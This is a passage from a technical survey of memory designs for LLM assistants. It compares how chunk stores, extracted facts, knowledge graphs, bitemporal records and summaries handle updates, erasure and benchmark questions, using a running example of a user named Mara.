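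*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* describes a routine for designing and changing a schema. Developers begin with the questions that users expect to ask and choose the smallest schema that can answer them. They extend it later if users repeatedly ask for a detail it lacks. With each change, they update the tables, extraction prompts and checks together, fill in old rows where possible and mark the rest as unknown.

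Defining a database schema in advance suits a shop or a clinic, which knows what it needs to record. A general assistant can't know what its users will ask later. In one week, a user might mention a cat, a quarrel with her landlord and a song she liked. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* describes systems that begin with a schema as laborious to set up and rigid afterwards.

### Objections from database research

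In *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026), Orogat and Mansour answer their own question with a no. Databases work on single records, which a program can create, read, update or delete. They argue that memory has to be correct as a whole and over time, and they trace one failure to each operation:

- **Create** adds a fact again each time the user repeats it, so the store fills with duplicates.
- **Update** changes one record without reconsidering others that depend on it.
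- **Delete** removes records because they are old or space is short, not because they are unimportant.
- **Read** leaves the store unchanged, so a fact that the user often needs gains no protection.

When Mara moves to Porto, her assistant should reconsider her dentist, pharmacy and delivery address. A relational database can check that a row in one table refers to a real row in another, but that check won't detect that a dentist in Leeds is no longer convenient. Orogat and Mansour propose marking which facts depend on which, so that a change to one flags the others for review. A developer could build something similar from ordinary SQL triggers, which run a command whenever a row changes, but someone would still have to record that the choice of dentist depends on the city.

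Their objection to reading is less convincing. They require every retrieval to raise the importance of the facts it uses, while unused facts gradually fade from ordinary searches. Like MemoryBank's forgetting rule, this could hide Mara's test result. They acknowledge that it also creates a privacy risk when several customers share a store, because one customer's questions can make a topic more prominent in another's results, even if the system controls access to the content.

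Orogat and Mansour describe their claims as structural observations, not theorems, and report no benchmark results. They built a prototype, MemState, which keeps a history of values for each field and rejects changes that break its rules. It runs on Kuzu, an existing graph database, so a conventional database can at least support the behaviour they want. They regard this as a compatibility layer and would prefer a new kind of database with these operations built in.

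## Facts that change: updating, superseding and deleting

A new statement can affect what a store already holds in four ways:

- A correction shows that an old statement was never true. Mara's test on 10 March did this to her suspicion about peanuts.
- A change ends something that was true until then. Mara did live in Leeds before 2 April.
- An addition leaves the old statement true. The €25 that Mara paid in May doesn't replace the €40 she paid in March.
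- A retraction withdraws a statement and puts nothing in its place. Suppose that in June Mara tells the assistant to ignore her instruction about cashews.

Each form of memory has to handle these cases differently.

| Form | Correction (peanuts) | Change (Porto) | Addition (€25) | Retraction (cashews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Find the test as well as the suspicion | Find the move and its date | Find both payments | Find the withdrawal as well as the instruction |
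| Summary | Rewrite the sentence about peanuts | Replace the city | Add the payment | Remove the instruction |
| Extracted facts | Mark the suspicion as refuted | End the Leeds fact and add Porto | Add a fact | Mark the instruction as withdrawn |
| Knowledge graph | Mark the link as never true | Put an end date on the Leeds link and add a new link | Add an event node | Put an end date on the instruction's link |
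| Database | Correct the value | Put an end date in the Leeds row and insert a new row | Insert a row | Mark the row as withdrawn |

With raw text, the program doesn't have to reconcile Mara's statements when she makes them, because the search and the reader do that later. With the other forms, the program has to decide how to reconcile them as it writes, and it can decide wrongly. It could mistake the two payments for an old price and a new one, or treat the flat in Leeds as contradicting her move to Porto, although both statements are true until June.

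Updates can be hard to find in raw text because people often mention a new value only in passing. *MoM* (2026) describes a runner who first states a best time of 27:12 for 5 kilometres and later talks about beating a best of 25:50. A search for the runner's best time typically returns 27:12 because the earlier message is worded more like the question.

### Add, update, delete or do nothing

Systems that maintain extracted facts usually choose among four operations, which the original Mem0 called ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NONE. UPDATE replaces the text of an old fact, and NONE leaves the store unchanged.

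For Mara's move, the model should update "Mara lives in Leeds" to "Mara lives in Porto" and add a fact about the flat. For her second payment, it should choose ADD, because an update would overwrite the €40. If she mentions Porto again a week later, it should choose NONE.

Overwriting keeps the store short and the current value easy to find, but it destroys the old value. *PACMI* (2026), a paper on outdated memories, tested a system in which a language model rewrote each memory in place. The system correctly answered only 42% of questions about past values. *MoM* adds that a system can't undo a mistaken update if it has discarded the earlier value.

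Web-browsing agents have a similar problem. *AMBER* (2026) measured how long agents that rewrite their memory at every step kept an error message from a website. The message was still in memory after two steps in 25.6% of runs, and after five steps in 0.8%. These agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that only added to their memory.

### Two time spans for every fact

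Instead of overwriting a fact, a system can keep every version and record two time spans for each. Valid time is the period when the fact was true in the world, and transaction time is the period when the system treated it as true. Database researchers call such a record bitemporal.

Niksarli and Baheti (2026), in *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents*, describe a store of this kind, built on the graph database Neo4j. Each memory has one permanent node, linked to a separate node for each version of its content. Each version has a start and an end for both spans, and an empty end means that the span is still open. To find what was true on date v, according to what the system believed on date t, a search applies two conditions:

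```
valid_from <= v  and  (valid_to is empty or v < valid_to)
tx_from    <= t  and  (tx_to is empty    or t < tx_to)
```

Suppose that Mara's assistant first recorded on 3 March that she lived in Leeds. After the move and the allergy test, a complete bitemporal record would have these rows:

| Row | Statement | True in the world | Believed by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mara lives in Leeds | From 3 March | 3 March to 2 April |
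| 2 | Mara lives in Leeds | 3 March to 2 April | From 2 April |
| 3 | Mara lives in Porto | From 2 April | From 2 April |
| 4 | Peanut allergy: possible | From 3 March | 3 March to 10 March |
| 5 | Peanut allergy: no | From 3 March | From 10 March |

If someone asks on 9 May where Mara lived on 20 March, v is 20 March and t is 9 May, and only row 2 fits. Row 3 gives her current home. The peanut rows show how a correction differs from a change. Row 5 covers the same period in the world as row 4, because only the system's record changed on 10 March, not Mara's allergy. Row 4 still explains why the assistant was careful with peanuts on 5 March, and why she took the test.

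Row 2 is easy to leave out. Niksarli and Baheti describe an update operation that closes the transaction time of the old version and creates a new version, which would produce only rows 1 and 3. A search for 20 March, using what the system believes on 9 May, would then find nothing. Their tool for searching the past sets only the valid date, so a search for 9 May would return both Leeds and Porto. Their delete operation closes both spans, so deleting the Leeds memory and saving Porto as a new one would keep Leeds out of the results for 9 May.

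Niksarli and Baheti tested retrieval on 60 LongMemEval questions, ten of each type. For questions about updated facts, the right answer was among the first ten results 80% of the time, whether or not the search filtered by date. On eight questions about time, filtering reduced successes from five to three. The system fetched 100 candidates from all versions and then filtered them, which sometimes pushed the right answer out of the first ten. The test apparently saved every user message as a new memory, so it provides little evidence about the update operation.

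Zep also keeps superseded facts. When Mara moves from Leeds to Porto, it can put an end date on her link to Leeds and add a link to Porto. Orogat and Mansour consider this the strongest mechanism among the memory systems they reviewed, but note that it works on one link at a time, so the link to her dentist in Leeds would stay unchanged. *MoM* argues that because Zep settles conflicts by their timestamps, it can't leave a conflict open or reverse a decision. MoM instead gives the reader one current value per key and records what each value replaced, so it can restore the old value if the user takes back the new one.

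### The audit of Mem0's write decisions

Bao and colleagues checked how often Mem0 used its operations on LoCoMo and LongMemEval. They counted an update as effective only if it changed the stored text.

| | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Write decisions, including NONE | 33,902 | 428,858 |
| Proposed updates and deletions | 4.39% | 2.46% |
| Effective updates and deletions | 1.90% | 1.34% |

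More than half of the proposed changes on LoCoMo had no effect, and many of the proposed updates were duplicates or malformed. Bao and colleagues then ran Mem0 on LoCoMo with changes switched off, so that each proposed update became an addition and each proposed deletion did nothing.

| Question type | Questions | All operations | Additions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 841 | 77.05% | 78.28% |
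| Multi-hop | 282 | 63.24% | 64.66% |
| Time | 321 | 49.74% | 53.06% |
| General knowledge | 96 | 53.47% | 60.42% |
| All | 1,540 | 67.36% | 69.42% |

The gain of 2.06 points amounts to about 32 questions, which is small given the known errors in LoCoMo's reference answers. The result is evidence that Mem0's updates and deletions didn't help, but weaker evidence that they did harm. Mem0's current version only adds facts.

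Updates can be important even when they make up a small share of write decisions. Mara's move might be one decision among a thousand, but every delivery after 2 April depends on it.

### Updates on HaluMem

The *HaluMem* benchmark (2025) has two sets of conversations, Medium and Long, and contains far more changed facts than LoCoMo. Hu and colleagues used the Medium set to compare a store that only adds facts with one that can also update them or do nothing, leaving out deletion. Llama 3.1 8B extracted the facts and answered the questions.

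When the system could only add memories, one arrangement of the keys gave 28.2% correct answers. When it could also update memories or do nothing, the two arrangements tested gave 51.3% and 58.6%. With the extra operations, the system also extracted a larger share of the expected memories, but with slightly lower precision.

Accurate updating probably did not cause the whole gain. In one arrangement, only 14.2% of the updates were correct. The option to do nothing may have contributed a good deal by keeping out repeated facts, which would have taken up some of the places among the 20 best keys that the reader received. Hu and colleagues did not test the two operations separately.

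Other systems update more reliably. *MemReader* (2026) reports 94.55% correct updates on the same set for a small model trained to extract memories. Zep made 47.28% of the updates correctly and missed 52.31%, so almost none were wrong. However, MemOS had the highest answer accuracy, ahead of the MemReader models. Correct updates help little if the search or the reader fails afterwards.

### Working out the current state on MEME

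*MEME* (2026) describes how a program builds the benchmark's histories from a network of facts and rules, which lets it compute the correct state after a change. Names are invented to stop models from answering from their training. Four of the six question types concern change:

- Tracking asks for every value of a fact in order, such as Leeds and then Porto.
- Deletion asks about a fact that the user has told the assistant to remove.
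- Cascade asks for a value that follows from a stated rule. Mara might say that she will use a certain pharmacy if she moves to Porto, and later move there.
- Absence asks about a fact that a change has made uncertain, such as who Mara's dentist is after the move.

For the last three types, a system gets credit only if it also answers correctly before the change. Otherwise, a system that never stored Mara's instruction would pass a deletion question.

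Bao and colleagues gave three readers all the relevant sessions in order, which removes search as a cause of error.

| Question type | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 81.00% | 89.00% | 92.00% |
| Deletion | 39.00% | 46.00% | 86.00% |
| Cascade | 1.83% | 39.63% | 82.32% |
| Absence | 36.15% | 93.85% | 91.54% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked out most changes from the original words, while GPT-4o mini could usually list the old and new values but often couldn't say what followed from them. (The Absence scores may be slightly off. MEME's current version drops ten questions with wrong reference answers, and Bao and colleagues' question count suggests that they included them.)

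Retrieval can fail to find the evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 63% of the deletion questions and 24% of the absence questions when it had the full history, but only 29% and 18% when RAW-RAG chose the text. A question about Mara's dentist doesn't resemble a message about moving house, so a search by similarity can easily miss the move.

*MEME* tested six memory systems with GPT-4.1 mini. They averaged 35% on tracking, 17% on deletion, 3% on cascade and 2% on absence. In one cascade example, Graphiti, the open-source software behind Zep, had stored the rule, the old value and the change, but its search returned only the rule and the old value. Mem0's search returned the change, but the model reading the results still gave the old value.

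The largest improvement came from a simple system that keeps all its facts in one text file, once Claude Opus 4.7 managed the file. Opus wrote down which facts depended on which. When something changed, it looked for the facts that depended on it and rewrote them. On a set of 20 histories, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model managing the file | Deletion | Cascade | Absence | Tracking | Exact wording |
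|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20% | 0% | 8% | 70% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80% | 32% | 60% | 20% | 60% |

The file became much better at giving the current state but much worse at giving the history and the user's exact words. It also cost about 23 times as much. Opus did not produce the same gain in Mem0 or Graphiti, because splitting the text into facts and triples removed the wording that connected the facts.

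### When an old fact is worse than no memory

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that memory can be worse than no memory after a reversal. In the main test, a program with a store that only added items had a success rate of 21.0%, compared with 30.9% for the same program without memory. The paper's own system, also called TEPA, reached 95.0%.

In the test, a simple program chose tools for 160 tasks in four phases, with no language model or conversation involved. During the reversal phase, the tool that had worked before stopped working, and the program wasn't told. It was like an assistant that keeps sending Mara's parcels to Leeds and learns only that they haven't arrived.

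A store that overwrites old values also scored 21.0%. It saved a tool only after a success, so it kept the old entry until the program happened to find a tool that worked. The comparison is therefore a poor test of overwriting, but it shows the value of withdrawing an entry that keeps failing, even before a replacement is known.

TEPA does this by counting. If an entry has s successes and f failures, its estimated reliability is

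q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA withdraws the entry from searches but keeps it in an archive when q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be slow, since a tool that had worked 40 times would have to fail 95 times before its entry was withdrawn. A second rule therefore withdraws an entry when its recent success rate drops below 0.34, provided there are at least three outcomes.

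Zhou and colleagues also tested a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the contradictory numbered facts in MemoryAgentBench, where the new value is always given. The model answered 58.3% of questions correctly when every fact stayed active, and 89.0% with either overwriting or TEPA. But with a history of 262,000 tokens, it answered none correctly with TEPA and 35.0% with the store that kept everything. Both methods scored below 10% on questions that combine several facts. The numbered facts also follow fixed sentence patterns, unlike conversation, which let a program identify what each fact is about.

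Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, isolated the effect of an outdated fact on the model reading it. They used 74 questions from the same source and gave the model four statements for each, including the newest one. In one condition the other three were unrelated, and in the second the outdated statement replaced one of those three. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for the larger Qwen3-14B. In every error, the model answered with the outdated value, although the instructions explained that higher numbers meant newer statements.

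The benchmark probably exaggerates the effect, because many of its updates replace a true fact with a false one. In one history, the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* is first Pierre Beaumarchais and then Thomas Kyd, so a model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on its training. This would not happen with the fact that Mara lives in Leeds, because no model has learned it in training.

Most tests of conversational memory use histories written in advance, so they may understate the harm from outdated memories. *Experience Rot* (2026) studied agents whose earlier experience with a tool had become outdated. The agents succeeded in 46% of runs when they had gained the experience themselves, and in 58% when the researchers had written the history for them. Success rose to 88% when the written history included a step that checked the result, because the agents copied that step.

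### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in how many questions depend on a changed fact and in how well the reader copes with an old one. Zhou and colleagues' analysis suggests a rough formula for the gain from removing outdated facts from the search:

gain = c × ξ × η − h

Here c is the share of questions about a changed fact, ξ is the chance that the search returns the old value as well as the new one, and η is the chance that the reader then gives the old value. The last term, h, is the harm from wrong updates and lost history. Suppose that the search always returns both values (ξ = 1). Poikarayil and colleagues' results give η = 0.122 for Qwen3-14B and 0.554 for Qwen2.5-7B. Before subtracting h, the gains in percentage points would be:

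| Share of questions about a changed fact | Qwen3-14B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 15.6%, as in LongMemEval | 1.9 | 8.6 |
| 100% | 12.2 | 55.4 |

LoCoMo has no category for changed facts, so its c is probably small, and a few bad updates could cancel any gain. HaluMem has many changed facts, and Hu and colleagues used a small reader, so both c and η were probably large. MemoryAgentBench's numbered facts are an extreme case. A system gains less from removing old values when the reader is stronger, provided the reader also receives the dates.

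The two experiments that switched off operations also differed in what they removed. Bao and colleagues turned each update into an addition and kept the option to do nothing, so new information still entered the store and the model could still reject duplicates. Hu and colleagues' simpler store did not have the option to do nothing, so its larger loss is unsurprising.

Whether to overwrite old facts also depends on the questions the memory has to answer. A store that overwrites Leeds can more easily answer "Where does Mara live?", but it can't answer "Where did she live in March?" *PACMI* and MEME both found large losses on questions about the past when a model rewrote its memory. For agents that act on addresses, settings and schedules, *When Does Memory Help?* tentatively recommends a memory that overwrites. With retrieval, its agents often received old and new values together, and averaged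 them, asked the user or picked the old one. The paper also suggests that dates and sources would help agents choose between the values.

Poikarayil and colleagues recommend marking superseded facts as inactive while preserving their origin. Ordinary searches would then skip Leeds, but the fact would remain stored and a mistaken update could be reversed. A model would still have to recognise that Porto replaces Leeds, a step that Zep missed in about half of the cases on HaluMem.

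### Removing something on request

Keeping old versions becomes a problem when a user wants something erased. If Mara asks the assistant to forget her allergy test, deleting her message of 10 March isn't enough, because other parts of the store may contain copies of it.

| Where | What may survive |
|---|---|
| Raw chunks | A neighbouring chunk that overlaps with the deleted one |
| Summary | "She is allergic to cashews but not peanuts" |
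| Extracted facts | "Mara paid €40 for an allergy test on 10 March" |
| Knowledge graph | The node for the test, its links, and the descriptions of peanuts and cashews |
| Database | One row for the appointment and two for the results |
| General conclusion | "Mara is careful about what she eats" |

A bitemporal store is especially unsuitable for erasure requests unless it has a separate way to erase data. Niksarli and Baheti's delete operation only closes the two time spans and leaves the text and its embedding in place. Keeping them is useful if Mara changes her mind about cashews, but it doesn't meet a request to erase her medical history.

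MEME's deletion questions check whether the assistant stops reporting a fact, so they don't test erasure either. A system can pass while its store still holds both the original message and the request to remove it, and RAW-RAG depends on finding both.

To erase every copy, the program needs provenance links, which it can follow outwards from the deleted message:

```
affected = all items derived from the message, directly or indirectly
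delete the message and its embedding
for each item in affected, starting with those closest to the message:
    if none of its sources remain:
        delete the item and its embedding
    else:
        rewrite it from the remaining sources and embed it again
```

The program deletes the fact about the €40 payment because it has only one source. A summary of the whole spring has many sources, so a model has to rewrite it from the remaining messages. If the application kept no transcript, the model can only edit the old summary and may leave traces of the test. Rolling summaries are the hardest case, because each version after 10 March may have drawn on the one before it.

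*PACMI* similarly uses provenance to invalidate memories that depend on an outdated one. Outdated items still reached the prompt in its tests, with a score of 0.34 compared with 0.47 for a system modelled on A-Mem. Invalidation also leaves the old text in the store, so a request for erasure requires deleting it separately.

Deleting a correction can bring back the mistake. Once the test result is gone, the store contains only Mara's statement of 3 March that she may be allergic to peanuts, and the assistant may start avoiding peanuts. Before deleting the result, the program could show her the earlier statement and ask whether to delete that too.

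Tracing provenance also can't identify every record from which a reader could infer the deleted fact. Mara gave her cashew instruction on 9 May in a separate message, which doesn't derive from the test. It would remain after the deletion, and anyone who read it could guess that she has a cashew allergy.

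## Experiments that change only the stored form

A memory product combines a stored form with a search method, a reader, a prompt and often a rule for updates, and each team picks its own judge. If one product scores higher than another, any of these could be the reason. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory in the LLM Era*, removed some of the differences by running ten systems with the same readers and the same embedding model. The ranking still changed with the reader, as these F1 scores on LoCoMo show:

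| Reader | Zep | MemoryOS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.82 | 28.34 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 37.45 | 39.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.88 | 42.57 |

Zep keeps a graph, while MemoryOS sorts a conversation into short-, medium- and long-term stores. The graph looks clearly better with the smallest reader, worse with a larger reader from the same family, and equal with GPT-4o mini. None of the ten systems was a plain chunk store, so we can't tell from this comparison whether processing the text helped any of them.

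A controlled experiment keeps the search, reader, prompt and judge fixed and replaces only the contents of the store.

### Chunks, triples, facts and summaries side by side

Zeng, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Structural Memory of LLM Agents*, made the first broad comparison of this kind. They turned the same texts into triples, short facts, summaries and chunks of up to 1,000 tokens, then combined all four in a fifth store. GPT-4o mini answered questions from a prompt of at most 4,000 tokens.

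They also compared three search methods. The first searched once, and the second added reranking by a language model. In the third, repeated search, a model read the results, rewrote the question and searched again. The table gives F1 scores, and those for the three multi-hop benchmarks come from repeated search.

| Store | LoCoMo, one search | LoCoMo, repeated search | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
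|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks | 40.63 | 45.14 | 79.10 | 62.13 | 56.78 |
| Triples | 41.08 | 41.41 | 78.78 | 62.06 | 55.93 |
| Facts | 42.92 | 43.62 | 81.29 | 63.89 | 57.55 |
| Summaries | 44.94 | 43.93 | 78.11 | 62.35 | 53.12 |
| All four | 44.73 | 45.25 | 82.11 | 68.15 | 61.38 |
| Full text, no search | 41.82 | 41.82 | 75.77 | 54.33 | 51.60 |

The choice of form made little difference on LoCoMo. With one search, the best form scored 4.3 points higher than the worst, and repeated search alone raised the score for chunks by 4.5 points. The team used only 191 LoCoMo questions, so differences of this size could be due to chance. Large chunks were also at a disadvantage, because a 4,000-token prompt can hold dozens of short facts but only about four chunks of the maximum size.

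On the multi-hop benchmarks, the store with all four forms scored 0.8 to 4.3 points higher than the next best, the store with only facts. Having several wordings of the same information to match may have helped the search.

Zeng and colleagues also tried using the stored items only to find the original documents, which they then gave to the reader model. This helped on tasks that need a broad view of a long text, but on LoCoMo and HotpotQA the model did better with the items themselves. Hu and colleagues later found the opposite for graphs on LongMemEval. The small prompt may explain the LoCoMo and HotpotQA results, because whole documents would quickly fill it.

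The multi-hop texts averaged between 985 and 2,558 tokens, so a current assistant would have no reason to search them instead of reading them whole. Reader models have also improved since December 2024, and most later studies score answers with a language model instead of F1.

### Chunks and extracted items in one pipeline

Tao An (2026), in *Fidelity Before Structure*, compared two forms in much more detail. The paper first appeared in January 2026 and now includes runs from as late as November. Its pipeline has five steps:

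1. The system fills the store, either with 512-character chunks or with items that GPT-4o mini extracts from 40 turns at a time.
2. A search that combines embeddings with word matching finds 30 candidates.
3. A reranker keeps the best 15.
4. GPT-4o answers from these, with the session dates in view.
5. GPT-4o mini marks the answer right or wrong.

Only the first step changes. Each extracted item has one of eight types, such as reminder, event or relationship, and contains a short statement, an exact quotation and any expression of time. For Mara, one item might be an event with the statement "Mara paid €40 for an allergy test on 10 March" and her own words as the quotation.

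The main test used the 699 LoCoMo questions that are neither single-hop nor adversarial.

| Memory | All | Multi-hop | Time | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 59.9% | 57.4% | 62.3% | 59.4% |
| Chunks | 43.9% | 35.5% | 50.2% | 47.9% |
| Extracted items, with links between them | 28.0% | 22.3% | 31.2% | 34.4% |
| Ordinary chunk baseline with a reranker | 30.5% | 41.1% | 16.5% | 45.8% |
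| Ordinary chunk baseline | 27.6% | 34.8% | 14.0% | 52.1% |
| Rolling summary | 5.7% | 5.3% | 0.9% | 22.9% |
| Last five turns only | 5.0% | 3.9% | 0.3% | 24.0% |

Chunks beat extracted items on every type of question. On LoCoMo's 841 single-hop questions, which An tested separately, the lead grew to 33 points (82.6% to 49.3%). On LongMemEval, chunks scored 67.4% and items 45.4%. Among answerable LongMemEval questions, the lead was smallest for updated facts (77.8% to 69.4%), and with only 72 questions, that difference could be due to chance.

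When An rescored the main test with F1, which gives partial credit to incomplete answers, chunks' lead shrank from 15.9 points to 5.0. The small F1 differences that Zeng and colleagues reported could therefore hide larger differences in the number of correct answers.

### A baseline without dates

The ordinary chunk baseline scored only 27.6%, although its chunks were the same size as the main pipeline's. It searched with embeddings alone and gave the reader 10 chunks instead of 15. More importantly, its chunks had no session dates.

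On questions about time, the baseline scored 14.0% and the main pipeline 50.2%. On the other 378 questions combined, they scored 39.2% and 38.6%. The missing dates therefore account for nearly the whole gap, and leaving them out lowered the score about as much as replacing the chunks with extracted items did. If a chunk includes Mara's message "I moved to Porto today" but not its date, the reader can't tell when she moved.

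This also changes the meaning of one of An's main findings, that extraction did no better than an ordinary chunk store (28.0% and 27.6%). The extracted items had dates, which the baseline lacked. On the questions that were not about time, the extracted items scored 25.4%, nearly 14 points below the baseline.

### Other explanations for the gap

Chunks might have scored higher because they gave the reader more text, because word matching favours the original wording, or because the extraction model was weak. An tested these possibilities one at a time. The gaps below are calculated from unrounded scores.

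| Change to the main test | Chunks | Items | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | 28.0% | 15.9 |
| No overlap between chunks | 42.8% | 28.0% | 14.7 |
| Up to 60 items instead of 15 | 43.9% | 29.2% | 14.7 |
| Search by embeddings only | 41.8% | 27.5% | 14.3 |
| Extraction from whole sessions | 43.9% | 29.2% | 14.7 |
| No LoCoMo-like examples in the extraction prompt | 43.9% | 28.5% | 15.5 |
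| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as reader, Claude Haiku 4.5 as extractor | 53.9% | 33.2% | 20.7 |

Seven judges from five companies scored the same answers, and the gaps ranged from 13.0 to 17.0 points. On three of the ten conversations, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o as the extractor barely changed the score for items, from 29.7% to 30.3%.

Part of the gap comes from the length of the items. To measure this, An stored unchanged sentences about as short as the items and used GPT-4o mini as the reader. Chunks scored 42.8% and items 26.5%. The short sentences scored 36.2% when the prompt contained as much text as the chunks provided. Cutting the conversation into small pieces therefore accounts for 6.6 of the 16.3 points, and most of the rest comes from rewriting it.

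The reader scored about 36% with 60 or 90 near-verbatim statements like those in EMem, compared with 47.4% with chunks and 30.2% with items in the same batch. The test did not include EMem's own filter for irrelevant statements.

Removing words from the chunks also lowered accuracy. When An deleted tokens at random, the score fell from 43.9% with all tokens kept to 9.0% with a fifth kept. The score fell far less when a model removed the less important words. Cutting the text to three quarters of its length this way lowered the score by only half a point, although cutting it to half lowered the score by 10.5 points.

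An examined questions that the reader answered correctly from chunks but not from items. For 58 of them, a single turn of the conversation contained the words of the answer. In 17 of these cases, those words appeared nowhere in the items, and in 23 they appeared only in raw text attached to an item. One such answer was that a speaker called Caroline was single. In the remaining 18 cases, the extractor had recorded the fact but the search or the reader missed it.

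Extraction may lower scores by less than the 15.9 points measured in the main test. In a simpler pipeline with no reranker and GPT-4o mini as the reader, the items scored 42.5% and the chunks 47.1%, a gap of 4.6 points. The paper attributes the wider gap in the main test to the reranker. But in an earlier run of the main pipeline, removing the reranker reduced the score for items from 28.6% to 20.9%, so something else in that pipeline probably lowered the items' score.

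The official Mem0 software also did worse than chunks. With GPT-4o as the reader and the usual 1,540 LoCoMo questions, Mem0 scored 54.7% with 30 facts per question, while chunks scored 69.9% with 15 per question. More than half of that gap came from questions about time, on which Mem0 scored 19.3% and chunks 59.2%. On multi-hop questions, their scores differed by only 2.1 points.

### Planted facts, where extraction won

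An also wrote 50 artificial conversations of 50 turns, each with four facts planted near the beginning. One of these facts was the instruction "Please use type hints everywhere". Type hints are notes in program code that state what kind of value a variable holds. A summary kept the preference for type hints but dropped "everywhere", just as a summary of Mara's conversation could drop her exception for cashews.

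On questions about one planted fact, the reader reproduced the exact wording 93.0% of the time from extracted items and 90.5% from chunks, but only 14.0% from summaries. The extracted items did well because each included a quotation.

A second set of questions were about reasons and consequences, such as why someone had made a decision, and each took two or three planted facts to answer. The pass rate was 81.0% with items, 55.5% with the ordinary chunk baseline and 25.0% with the main chunk pipeline. These conversations suit extraction unusually well, because every planted fact is a single clear statement that fits one of the item types. Extraction may therefore be a better choice for orders or bookings than for casual talk.

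The two chunk systems scored 30 points apart even though both used chunks of the same size, which is a reason for caution about this test. Doubling the chunk size raised the baseline to 63.0%. An draws no conclusions about search methods from it.

### Questions without an answer

Chunks did worse than extracted items on LoCoMo's 446 adversarial questions, where the right response was to decline. The reader declined 6.5% of the time with chunks and 15.0% with items. On LongMemEval's 30 questions with a false premise, it declined 46.7% of the time with chunks and 43.3% with items, compared with 70.0% for the ordinary chunk baseline.

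A chunk store is likely to return a passage on the right subject. If someone asks what Mara's hazelnut test cost, the search will find the €40 allergy test, and the reader may give that price. A smaller store has fewer misleading passages to return, so the advantage of extracted items here may come only from what they leave out.

An tried three remedies with GPT-4o mini as the reader. All three made the system decline more often, but it also declined questions it could have answered.

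| Remedy | Correctly declined | Answerable questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 43.1% to 44.6% |
| Decline if the best reranker score is low | 55.6% | 25.3% |
| Ask a model first whether the evidence is sufficient | 59.4% | 25.6% |
| Answer, then check the answer against the evidence | 58.1% | 22.3% |

### Cost per correct answer

Extracted items are shorter than chunks, so each answer costs less. With GPT-4o as the reader, answering the 699 questions cost $2.33 with items, including $0.13 for extraction, and $3.84 with chunks. But items produced fewer correct answers, so the costs per 1,000 correct answers were closer, at $11.90 with items and $12.50 with chunks.

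With GPT-4o mini as the reader, the order reverses, and items cost more in total ($0.27) than chunks ($0.23). Reading is so cheap with this model that extraction makes up about half of the cost for items. Given each store's accuracy with that reader, 1,000 correct answers cost roughly $1.40 with items and $0.80 with chunks.

Each of the ten conversations had about 70 questions. With fewer, the one-off cost of extraction would weigh more heavily.

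### Why summaries did well in one study and badly in others

*Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) changed the stored form inside an existing system, LightMem. The system stored the user's messages unchanged, as one summary per session, or as compressed text that kept the original phrasing but dropped filler. *AgentMemBench* (Cherif, 2026) compared a search over individual turns with summaries, a graph and a window of recent turns. The LoCoMo results for summaries differ greatly across these two studies and the two earlier ones.

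| Study | Summaries used | Measure | Summaries | Original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | One for each document, found by search | F1 | 44.9 | 40.6 |
| Zhou, Zhou and colleagues | One for each session, from the user's messages | F1 | 15.6 | 38.9 |
| Cherif | One for every eight turns | F1 | 4.6 | 11.2 |
| An | One for the whole conversation, updated every 40 turns | Judge | 5.7% | 43.9% |

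The best and worst results are the easiest to reconcile. Zeng and colleagues gave the search many summaries to choose from, each covering one part of the text, and asked for key details as well as the general content. The rolling summary in *Fidelity Before Structure* went through around seven rounds of compression to cover a conversation of about 294 turns. It lost almost every date and scored less than a point higher than keeping only the last five turns.

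Separate summaries are not enough by themselves, however, since those in LightMem also did badly. They may have contained less detail, although we can't tell from the scores alone. The compressed version, which kept the original phrasing, scored 38.6 on LoCoMo, almost the same as raw text. It did much worse on LongMemEval, where 10.7% of replies contained the reference answer word for word, compared with 26.0% for raw text and 11.7% for summaries. Compression that does little harm on one benchmark may therefore remove information needed for another.

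Cherif's results are weaker evidence. The search over turns found 57.3% of the relevant LoCoMo sessions in its first five results, compared with 0.5% for summaries and 0.1% for the graph. But the system apparently joined all the summaries without ranking them, in which case a measure of the first five results would miss most of them. The system built the graph with spaCy, a conventional language-processing library, instead of a language model. The reported prompt sizes are also hard to explain, because five turns of about 20 tokens each should total about 100 tokens, not 5,100. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, both answered the questions and judged how well the evidence supported the answers.

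### Graphs and finer extraction within one product

Mem0 comes in versions with and without a graph, and comparing the two is a fairer test of the graph's effect than comparing Mem0 with Zep. In the experiments by Wu, Lin and colleagues, adding the graph changed F1 by less than two points each time and did not consistently raise or lower it.

| Benchmark and reader | Mem0 | Mem0 with a graph |
|---|---|---|
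| LoCoMo, Qwen2.5-7B | 26.58 | 27.71 |
| LoCoMo, Qwen2.5-72B | 32.38 | 32.07 |
| LongMemEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 32.46 | 30.66 |
| LongMemEval, Qwen2.5-72B | 37.85 | 38.47 |

They recommend keeping the original dialogue, partly because Mem0 often did better without the graph. These overall scores are only weak evidence that it did. There is a clearer sign of loss on questions about the assistant's own statements, where Mem0 with the smaller reader scored 18.18 with the graph and 32.35 without it.

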